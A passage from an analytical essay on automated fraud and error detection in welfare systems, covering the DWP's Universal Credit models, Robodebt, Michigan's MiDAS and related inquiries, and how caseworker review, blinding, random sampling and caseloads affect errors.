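Choosing cases by hand does not avoid the problem, because caseworkers also have habits. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city compared the two methods in a 2023 pilot of Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. The city trained the model on past investigations and left out characteristics such as nationality and gender. The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In the pilot with real applications, the model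 instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

Amsterdam's decision was sensible, but it doesn't mean the caseworkers were good at choosing which applications to investigate. They and the model may have been equally poor at it. The comparison also could not reveal errors in applications that neither would have picked. To find those, the city would have had to investigate a random sample as well.

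### Universal Credit advances

One of the DWP's fraud checks includes a form of blinding and a control sample. New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until their first regular payment. The DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. It used to require claimants to attend an appointment before it paid. Since May 2022 it has used a machine learning model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the DWP withholds the money until a caseworker has reviewed the request.

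The caseworker does not see the score or know that a model made the referral. The model's referrals also arrive mixed with requests from a control group. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, says this is meant to reduce human bias. In the same entry, DWP withholds the model's design and most details of its data, saying they could help fraudsters.

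The DWP's design is better than that of the Dutch childcare system, whose staff knew that an application had a high risk score but not why. DWP caseworkers don't see the score, so they can neither defer to it nor adhere to it selectively. The blinding is only partial, though. Caseworkers know that something has held up the request and can still see the claimant's age and other details, so one who is prejudiced against a group can still act on that prejudice.

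Adding a control group only slightly lowers the caseworker's general level of suspicion when most referrals still come from the model. Suppose 15% of flagged requests and 5% of all requests are fraudulent. If nine in ten referrals come from the model and one in ten from a random sample, 14% of the caseworker's cases will be fraudulent, so the caseworker will learn to expect fraud almost as often as if every referral had come from the model. But mixing the two groups prevents the caseworker from treating flagged requests more harshly than the others, provided nothing in the file reveals which requests were flagged. This makes the comparison between the groups much more credible.

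The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. If caseworkers had known which requests the model had flagged, some of this advantage might have come from their suspicion of those requests. The assessment says, confusingly, that the random sample combines requests the model considers low-risk and high-risk "in equal proportions". This presumably means that the DWP takes the same fraction of each group. It cannot mean half and half, because half the sample would then have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests, and the model could be at most twice as effective as random selection.

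A model can be 2.9 times as good as chance at finding fraud and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. The DWP has not published the share of flagged requests that caseworkers refused, but its other figures allow a rough guess. It estimates that fraud and error in advances came to no more than £60 million in 2024-25, or 7.5% of the money it advanced. If at most 7.5% of the random sample was also fraudulent, the share of flagged requests that were fraudulent was at most 2.9 times that, or about 22%.

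### Referrals and refusals by nationality and age

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups, and how often caseworkers then refused the flagged requests. The results are ratios, so 2 means twice the comparison group's rate. The last column is the product of the two ratios, and compares how common refusals after a flag were among all requests from each group.

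| Group | Comparison group | Flagged by the model | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused, among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
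| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.33 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The unusual figure for people aged 66 and over is based on only 0.1% of the data. People of that age can usually claim Universal Credit only if they have a younger partner or have moved from tax credits.

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more reliable and more worrying. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but flags on the older group were much less likely to lead to a refusal. The model seems to count something as a sign of fraud that often isn't one in this age group.

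The figures on nationality are harder to interpret. Flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals were about equally likely to be refused, so the flags were about equally accurate for both groups. But a much larger share of requests from non-UK nationals were flagged and then approved. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and caseworkers refuse 20 of them. The ratios then imply that it flags 227 of every 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals and that caseworkers refuse 44. So 80 requests from UK nationals and 183 from non-UK nationals are delayed and then paid.

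The DWP regards a result as good if the two ratios are consistent, and on this basis it found the model unsatisfactory for non-UK nationals and older claimants. The National Audit Office describes both groups as over-referred. But the DWP's test is poor, because even a perfect model, which flags every fraudulent request and no others, can fail it. If one group makes twice as many fraudulent requests as another, the perfect model will flag it twice as often, and caseworkers will refuse every flagged request from both. The ratios will then be 2 and 1, which the DWP would count as inconsistent.

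The test can also miss a problem. The DWP was satisfied with the result for couples because both ratios were below 1. But if caseworkers refused 20% of flagged requests from single people, they refused less than 5% of those from couples. The model should probably flag couples much less often than it does.

It would be more useful to know how many legitimate requests from each group the model delays, and how much fraud it misses in each. The control sample could supply the second figure, since it includes requests that the model scored as low-risk, but the published results do not break it down by group. The results omit race, sex and disability altogether, because the DWP requires answers from at least 70% of people before it analyses such a characteristic, and too few flagged claimants had filled in the optional equality questionnaire. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*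 (Trendall, 2026) quotes evidence to Parliament in which Amnesty International warned that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

In all these figures, a caseworker's refusal also counts as proof of fraud. If caseworkers are too strict with non-UK nationals, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check, some of the refusals are mistakes and the flags are less accurate than they look. The mistakes may then affect later flags, because the DWP feeds the results of reviews back into the model. Hiding the score from caseworkers does not prevent this, since they can make the same mistake about a request from the control group.

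### What newer assessments add

An earlier analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. After the 2025 assessment, the DWP promised to retrain the model. It sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness in a *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published in September.

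The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model separately. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026), it accepts that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and concludes that the EU citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. It based this partly on classified information from the DWP.

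This should reassure anyone who feared that the DWP had copied the Dutch childcare model, but it does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A model can do that without nationality data if it uses other facts that are more common among recent migrants, such as a short history at an address. The authority's conclusion could still be right if retraining has removed the difference, or if the difference mainly affects people from outside the EU, but its public summary gives no figures on either.

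The financial case for the model is weak. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to the committee from the department's top civil servant, reports that over three years caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. Schofield credits other controls with preventing much more fraud. The DWP cannot say what the model cost. He also writes that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure how much fraud there is in advances. The model's control sample could provide an estimate, though a quick check before payment will miss some fraud that a full investigation would find.

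In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister replied that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures (*Social Security Benefits*, Spencer and Greenwood, 2026). That statement may be literally true if the DWP does not count a caseworker's review of an advance as a fraud investigation. But a model has still flagged the person waiting for the money, and Binns and Veale warn that this kind of early stage is easy to overlook.

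### Targeted Case Reviews

Advances are small and the check is short. The DWP's Targeted Case Reviews, which look for errors in existing Universal Credit claims, are much more demanding. Claimants normally have two weeks to send evidence, and the DWP can suspend their payments if they do not. An agent then interviews the claimant by phone. The programme began in February 2022 with seven agents and had 3,100 by April 2024, when the DWP was preparing to hire a contractor to supply more. The contractor's staff gather evidence but must pass any case that needs a decision to the DWP.

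Simple rules select most claims by looking for behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. The DWP picks some others at random, to check that no new kinds of error are spreading. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) shows how the results changed as the programme grew:

| Year | Reviews completed | Claims found to be incorrect | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
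| 2022-23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023-24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024-25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |

About 736,000 people went through a review in 2024-25 that found nothing wrong. The 20% recorded as "incorrect" also includes people whom the DWP was paying too little, so it is not a fraud rate.

Some decline was likely, since an agency that reviews more claims has to go beyond the most suspicious ones. In the same year, the DWP found errors in 24% of the random sample of claims it uses for its national fraud and error statistics, a higher rate than among the claims the rules selected. According to the National Audit Office, the two rates are not really comparable because the national statistics count any error of 10p or more, while the reviews target larger ones. The rules may therefore find errors worth more in total than random selection would, even if they find fewer of them.

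The DWP could test its selection rules fairly by comparing the claims they select with those it already picks at random for Targeted Case Reviews. If the same kind of agent reviews both groups in the same way, without knowing how each claim was chosen, any difference in the number or value of errors must come from the selection rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the published figures combine the two groups.

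Such a comparison will soon matter more. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews, and that staff would still make all the decisions. If the DWP trains such a model only on completed reviews, the model will learn mostly from people whom the old rules picked, even if staff decide every case.

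Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme, based on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. It questions how the DWP can keep the process fair as it extends the scheme to millions of people. Their larger project with the Welfare Benefits Unit, an advice organisation, led to the report *Millions Reviewed* (September 2026), available from the Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page. Interviews with claimants can show what a review demands of them, but not how the agents interpreted the evidence or whether they started out suspicious.

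Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reports the case of a 64-year-old woman in Bristol, whom the outlet calls Jane. Her review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and led to a demand for nearly £2,000. Her doctor told the DWP that she was a suicide risk. The department started another review less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised, but restarted that review in March 2026 and began another in November, again less than six months after the last one ended. It has since told her that there will be no more. Her case shows that a review can do serious harm whatever its outcome, but it is not typical, and the article does not say what triggered each review.

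### What blinding and random checks cost

Blinding requires few resources, but it takes away information that a caseworker may need. If a model flags a claim because two records give different addresses, a caseworker who knows this can settle the matter with one phone call, while one who doesn't may ask for six documents. An agency could get most of the benefit of both approaches by asking the caseworker for a provisional judgement before revealing the reason for the flag. Douglas County used this order for its risk scores, and its screeners hardly ever changed their minds, so an agency would also have to require its caseworkers to check the stated reason.

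The DWP has published no comparison between caseworkers who knew about the flag and those who didn't, so it is still unproven that hiding the flag reduces wrongful refusals there. The department could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers which requests the model had flagged. If that half refused more of the flagged requests than the other half did, without finding more real fraud, the difference would be due to confirmation bias.

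Random checks can reveal errors that flags miss and allow the agency to correct the records. In the two-group example, the agency reviewed 800 of 10,000 claims in group A, so each reviewed claim represents 12.5 claims, and the 40 errors represent 500. In group B, each reviewed claim represents 50, so the 10 errors also represent 500. The agency can still review risky claims more often, as long as every claim has some known chance of selection and the agency weights the results accordingly.

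If about 2% of unflagged claims are wrong, an agency needs to review a random sample of roughly 3,000 of them to estimate that rate to within half a percentage point. To get an equally precise estimate for each of ten groups, it needs to review about 30,000.

For advances, this would burden claimants little. The median delay for a flagged request that a caseworker approved was one day, although a day can matter to someone with no money, and some people also have to find extra evidence. For Targeted Case Reviews, the burden on both the DWP and claimants would be much heavier. The DWP spent about £358 million on 1.15 million reviews up to March 2025, or roughly £310 each, so 10,000 random reviews would cost about £3 million. If 24% of the claims contained an error, as in the national statistics, 7,600 people would have to prove that their claims were correct when nobody had reason to doubt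 them.

Reviewing claims at random is hard to justify to the people selected, but an agency that reviews more than 900,000 claims a year already puts the same burden on far more people whose claims turn out to be correct. A random sample of 10,000 would be about 1% of those reviews, and it could replace targeted reviews instead of adding to them. Some people in the sample would also gain, because reviews uncover underpayments.

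The DWP could reduce the harm further by checking randomly chosen claims against records it already holds before asking for documents, and by not threatening to suspend payments to people it has no reason to suspect. It could also excuse people who are seriously ill or who have recently had a review. Each exemption would make the sample less representative, so the department would need to record how many people it excused and why.

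## Inquiries into systems that removed human checks, and the staff warnings they found

The DWP still has a caseworker look at each advance that its model flags. Australia and Michigan largely removed that step from two systems for recovering benefit payments, and later had to cancel huge numbers of debts and fraud findings. An inquiry in Australia also found emails in which staff had warned of the problem at the time.

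### What compliance officers checked before Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover suspected welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard from 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which explains how the department handled suspected overpayments before the scheme.

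The department had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for their large discrepancies and likely overpayments. An officer read the file, asked the recipient about the discrepancy and, if that did not explain it, required the employer to supply more exact pay details. The officer could raise a debt only after these checks. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

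Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Recipients received a letter instructing them to go online and explain the difference. When they did not answer, had no documents, or agreed that the employer's figure was correct, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the difference in benefit as an overpayment. The department could then add a 10% penalty.

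From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 of these letters a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Some letters asked about income from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

### How an average creates a false debt

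Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 each, which comes to $26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights:

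| | Using her actual income | Using her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit she received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |
| Debt with a 10% penalty | $0 | $6,435 |

The software has the right total but puts half of it in the wrong part of the year. If the employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year, the average would have been correct and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to specify dates within the financial year. Under the old system, an officer could have resolved this by asking the employer when she had worked.

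Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version of the scheme. It had reason to expect to use averaging this often, because only about 40% of people had made contact during its 2015 pilots.

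Nobody knows how many of the debts were false. Some people had been overpaid, though not necessarily by the amount in the letter. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion because an average could not prove that anyone owed money. Officers had not gone back through each file to find the right amount.

### What Colleen Taylor reported

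Staff disappeared from Robodebt gradually. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of its work on officials' conduct, the scheme began with a "manual" version in which compliance officers still processed the cases, but under a new rule that the tax office's figure was enough to raise a debt if nobody contradicted it.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland who had seen the consequences in her own files, wrote to her supervisor and to the help desk for compliance staff. She objected that the department was asking officers to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). If she was right, these officers had the information to clear people but no authority to use it, so their review was already nominal months before the online system replaced most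 of it.

Another officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, has made a similar complaint in a legal claim. She alleges that when she raised concerns in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*. Melissa Donnelly, the public service union's national secretary, also said that managers had ignored or silenced frontline staff who spoke up, and had threatened some of them.

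By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), told staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income and calculated debts. In February, Taylor wrote to Campbell that Campbell was being misled and that the method had changed dramatically in the previous 18 months. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

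The email reached the people it was meant for. The exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme includes the department's draft reply to Taylor and an update with "new information" for that reply.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

Senior government officials had already heard most of what Taylor warned about. In November 2014 David Mason, an official in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, wrote that averaging did not follow the law. His department's lawyers raised the same concern. In January 2015 his colleague Andrew Whitecross told the Department of Human Services that the plan was probably unlawful and inaccurate, and would defeat the purpose of assessing income every fortnight. Inside the Department of Human Services, Tenille Collins was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups.

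The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and its drafters wrote that no new law was needed. The government expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but there was too little admissible evidence to prosecute them. It concluded that four other people, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison,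 had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Wilson had emailed her own concerns about averaging in January 2015, according to Macdonald. An official who recognises a fault early may still defend it once the programme is running and the minister has announced the savings.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report made later warnings easier to dismiss. It concluded that the system followed the law and raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers quoted it against their critics for the next two years.

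Appeals didn't expose the problem either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department obtained other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal had directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people with the same problem could not easily find them. The government backed down only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019 and the Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not support a debt.

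A separate disciplinary inquiry held the department's leaders responsible for how they had treated warnings. The New Daily (2024) reports that the public service commissioner found Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints. He also found that she had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate.

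The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency consult frontline staff about new programmes, give them better ways to provide feedback, and have managers review and answer it. It also wanted senior staff to spend time in frontline jobs. These measures would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because they help managers who do not know what is going wrong, and the people in charge had already been told. A recommendation that seems more relevant to that problem is that Cabinet ministers should receive, with each proposal, any legal advice on whether it needs a new law.

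### Michigan's two error rates

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency automated its fraud findings more completely. Its system, MiDAS, compared what claimants and employers had reported and flagged any mismatch. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, which many former claimants had no reason to check. Claimants had ten days to answer before they were sent a letter notifying them of a fraud charge. They then had 30 days to appeal before the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

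The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). GovTech reports that MiDAS reopened cases from as far back as 2007.

After complaints from a member of Congress and others, the agency re-examined its findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reviewed cases that the computer had decided alone separately from those with "some level of staff involvement". The figures for the first group come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, and those for the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017):

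| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings re-examined | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The 47.5% is an interim figure from May 2017, when the agency had reviewed about half of the roughly 28,000 cases in that group. When the review was nearly finished, GovTech still described the error rate as lower but significant.

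The 93% covers only the findings that MiDAS's computer made alone, though people often quote it as if it applied to all of them. According to Undark, the agency acknowledged that most cases ran from start to finish without human review, but by these counts somewhat fewer than half did. If 47.5% of the 28,000 cases in the second group were wrong, there would be about 34,000 false findings in total. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and describes a $20 million settlement for those who sued.

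The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and the ones they handled may have been stronger to begin with, so the figures do not establish that staff halved the error rate. The figures also include only people whom the agency found guilty of fraud, so they leave out anyone whom staff cleared.

We can't tell from the two error rates how much the human step helped, because very different levels of checking could produce the same 47.5%. Staff might have approved every flag they saw, if slightly more than half of those flags were right. Or the flags might have been as bad as those the computer handled alone, with only 70 in 1,000 correct. If staff then confirmed those 70 and dismissed all but 63 of the 930 wrong ones, they would have caught 93% of the errors, yet 47% of their findings would still be wrong. That second possibility is far-fetched, since the agency would have needed about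 210,000 flags to end up with 28,000 findings, but the truth could be almost anywhere between the two. Whatever the human step contributed, it was nowhere near enough, because almost half of the findings that staff had a part in were found to be wrong on a second review.

In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter, which is the Robodebt mistake on a smaller scale. A man who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the last seven would appear to have hidden his wages. The software's arithmetic was correct, so an employee could find the error only by asking the employer for the pay in each week.

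The agency stopped automating fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. A later state law bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. How much this protects claimants depends on what verification requires staff to do.

### A discretion that the software skipped

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, also involved automatic decisions about benefits, but it went wrong in a different way from Robodebt. The framework penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their income support, such as attending appointments or applying for jobs.

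In 2022 Parliament changed the law to give officials more discretion over whether to cancel someone's payments. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the computer system to match, so it went on cancelling payments without an official's judgement. This differs from the double-wages problem in Universal Credit, which staff could not correct because the law itself left them no choice.

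The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025, found these cancellations unlawful. The Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025) reports at least 964 of them between April 2022 and July 2024, and another 45 people whose payments the system automatically cancelled after officials had ordered a pause. The Ombudsman also found that the employment department had still not set up a framework of digital safeguards that the 2022 law required.

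The numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's. Some of the 964 might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances, but nobody can say how many because no official did so. The Ombudsman pointed out that a cancellation can be disastrous for a person with no other income.

A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), followed in December. It examined how the agencies were making amends and how they supervised the employment service providers whose decisions also affect jobseekers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) confirms that the department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. By the start of 2026, the department had agreed to repair the system, but it shared responsibility for some of the work with Services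 Australia, the agency that pays benefits.

### South Africa's appeals without new evidence

South Africa has not yet settled whether a similar arrangement is lawful. About 8 million people there receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month. People apply online, and software checks government and other databases for signs of income above R624 a month. The High Court in Pretoria ruled in January 2025 that six of the grant's regulations were unconstitutional. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) lists among them the online-only application, the database checks, and a rule that stopped rejected applicants from using new evidence in an appeal.

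The organisations that brought the case say that the databases wrongly exclude 33% of applicants and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures, but one would expect a very high rejection rate under a rule that bars new evidence, even with conscientious reviewers. If a database mistakes a loan from a cousin for income, and the applicant cannot submit a letter from the cousin, the reviewer has only the mistaken record to go on.

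The government appealed, arguing that expanding the grant as the court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### The Palmen memo

A few weeks after Taylor wrote to Campbell, Sandra Palmen sent her managers at the Dutch tax authority's benefits office a warning that they also failed to act on. Palmen was a specialist who advised the office on how to apply the rules. Her memo of 13 March 2017 concerned a fraud case known as CAF 11 or "Hawaï", in which the office had stopped parents' childcare benefit and demanded money back. She strongly criticised how the office had treated these parents and advised it to compensate them.

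The government later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that members of the benefits office's management team had discussed Palmen's memo in 2017. They did not follow her advice. According to a draft of PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), an official recalled in March 2020 that the office had rejected her proposal to end the case.

The case grew into the childcare benefits scandal, and the memo came to light only during the parliamentary inquiry of 2020. *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a letter to parliament, dates the memo's partial release to 20 October and its full release to 4 December. The minister responsible for benefits later agreed that acting on the memo at once could have prevented much misery (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

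Taylor handled individual files and could describe what officers were doing to them, but she was several ranks below anyone who could change the scheme. Palmen's job was to give this kind of advice, and she proposed a specific remedy to the people who could approve it. Her warning had no more effect than Taylor's, so a lack of standing or legal vocabulary among frontline staff cannot explain the failure.

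Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents. In September 2025 officials in the benefits service wrote an internal memo warning that parents were not getting all the relevant documents from their files. Her spokesperson told de Kruif that the memo never reached her (*Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*).

### What the failures have in common

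Staff in both countries noticed the errors well before the public did. Taylor's first emails came about eight months before the mass mailing of letters began, and Palmen's memo came more than three years before the inquiry.

Managers tended to treat a general fault as a local one. Taylor's first warning went to a help desk, which normally explains procedures to staff rather than questioning them. The Australian department fixed the debts that a tribunal had overturned but did not change its method. Palmen's memo was about a single case, which may have made it easier to see as a dispute over some parents in one file. Ontario's ministry left thousands of calls about its benefits software unreviewed, although each might have described a defect that affected many clients. If Blake's allegation is true, her team leader went further and treated her warning as a refusal to do the job.

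Agencies also had a financial incentive to process large numbers of cases. Australia's government budgeted for $1.1 billion in gross savings from 866,857 reviews. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to complete them, so the savings depended on not checking files properly. In Michigan, raising revenue was one of the purposes of MiDAS, and every fraud finding brought in a penalty. These incentives applied to whole agencies and are not evidence of how managers judged individual officers.

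All this evidence comes from disasters, so it is a poor guide to how often managers ignore warnings. Suppose that staff in many agencies give 1,000 serious warnings about their software. Managers fix the problem in 900 cases, which might leave no record beyond a closed ticket and a software update. Of the other 100, five become scandals that lead to public inquiries. Every inquiry will find an ignored warning, although managers acted on 90% of the warnings overall.

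Inquiries also have no reason to look for warnings that turned out to be wrong. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents, some of which probably contain staff objections to changes that later worked well. A manager in 2016 had to tell Taylor's email apart from those objections without knowing how the scheme would turn out. That is a partial excuse at most, because the manager could have pulled 50 of the disputed files and asked the employers when each person had worked.

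## Caseloads, targets and the time left for review

Checking a disputed file takes time, and staff who review flags often have little of it. Suppose a caseworker gets 30 flagged cases in a 7.5-hour day, which leaves 15 minutes for each. Confirming a flag takes 10 minutes, but overruling one takes 40 because the caseworker has to write down reasons. Every override then uses up the time of three further confirmations, so the number of overrides that fit into the day falls quickly as the caseload grows:

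| Flagged cases a day | Minutes available for each | Most overrides possible | Lowest possible agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 83% |
| 36 | 12.5 | 3 | 92% |
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If 12 of the 30 flags are wrong, dealing with all 30 properly would take 11 hours. To finish on time, the caseworker has to confirm seven of the 12 wrong flags.

These minutes are invented, but screening teams in Douglas County spent only about 12 minutes on an average report. Workload could therefore explain some very high agreement rates, such as that of the Polish counsellors who changed fewer than 1% of profiles. It could also lower agreement. If closing a flag takes one click and confirming it takes a long letter, a hurried caseworker will dismiss correct flags. A caseworker who is allowed to postpone cases can review some carefully and never open the rest.

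### Overrides as a budget

The five overrides in this example work like the limited budget in Pokharel and colleagues' model, where a caseworker may save an override for a better case. In their main theorem, how often the caseworker should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on how large the gains are. If every gain becomes 100 times larger, so does the value of a saved override, and the caseworker makes the same choices. They prove this by working backwards from the last period and showing that the factor of 100 cancels at each step.

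The distribution of gains from overrides matters because it can give caseworkers good reason to wait. Imagine two offices where a caseworker sees one case in each of two periods and can override only one decision. In both offices, half of all cases offer no gain. In the first office, each of the other cases offers a gain of 10. In the second, nine in ten of the other cases offer a gain of 2 and one in ten offers 82, so their average is also 10. Saving the override for the second period is therefore worth 5 in both offices, the average gain across all cases. The first caseworker will use it in the first period half the time, but the second will do so only 5% of the time. A manager might suspect the second caseworker of rubber-stamping, although both are following the best policy.

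Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offered more stability but had few places. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the usual placement, and counted any other placement as an override.

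Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of places. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the rule's prediction were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16% higher when about six more than usual had left the shelters.

Overrides also varied by day and month. Compared with Tuesday to Friday, the odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays and 24% lower at weekends. They were also lower in most months than in October, when the federal financial year begins. The model predicts this early use of overrides when gains are fairly even across cases, since waiting is then unlikely to turn up a much better one. But households that wait over a weekend may arrive on Monday in worse shape, which could raise the override rate even if no one is holding overrides back for later. Pokharel and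 colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

The study is reasonable evidence that caseworkers depart from a usual rule more readily when housing places are available. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to software, because a departure from the decision tree shows only that a placement was unusual, not that a caseworker rejected advice. The study measures a shortage of housing, so it does not show what happens when caseworkers run out of time.

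### Carer's Allowance alerts that nobody opened

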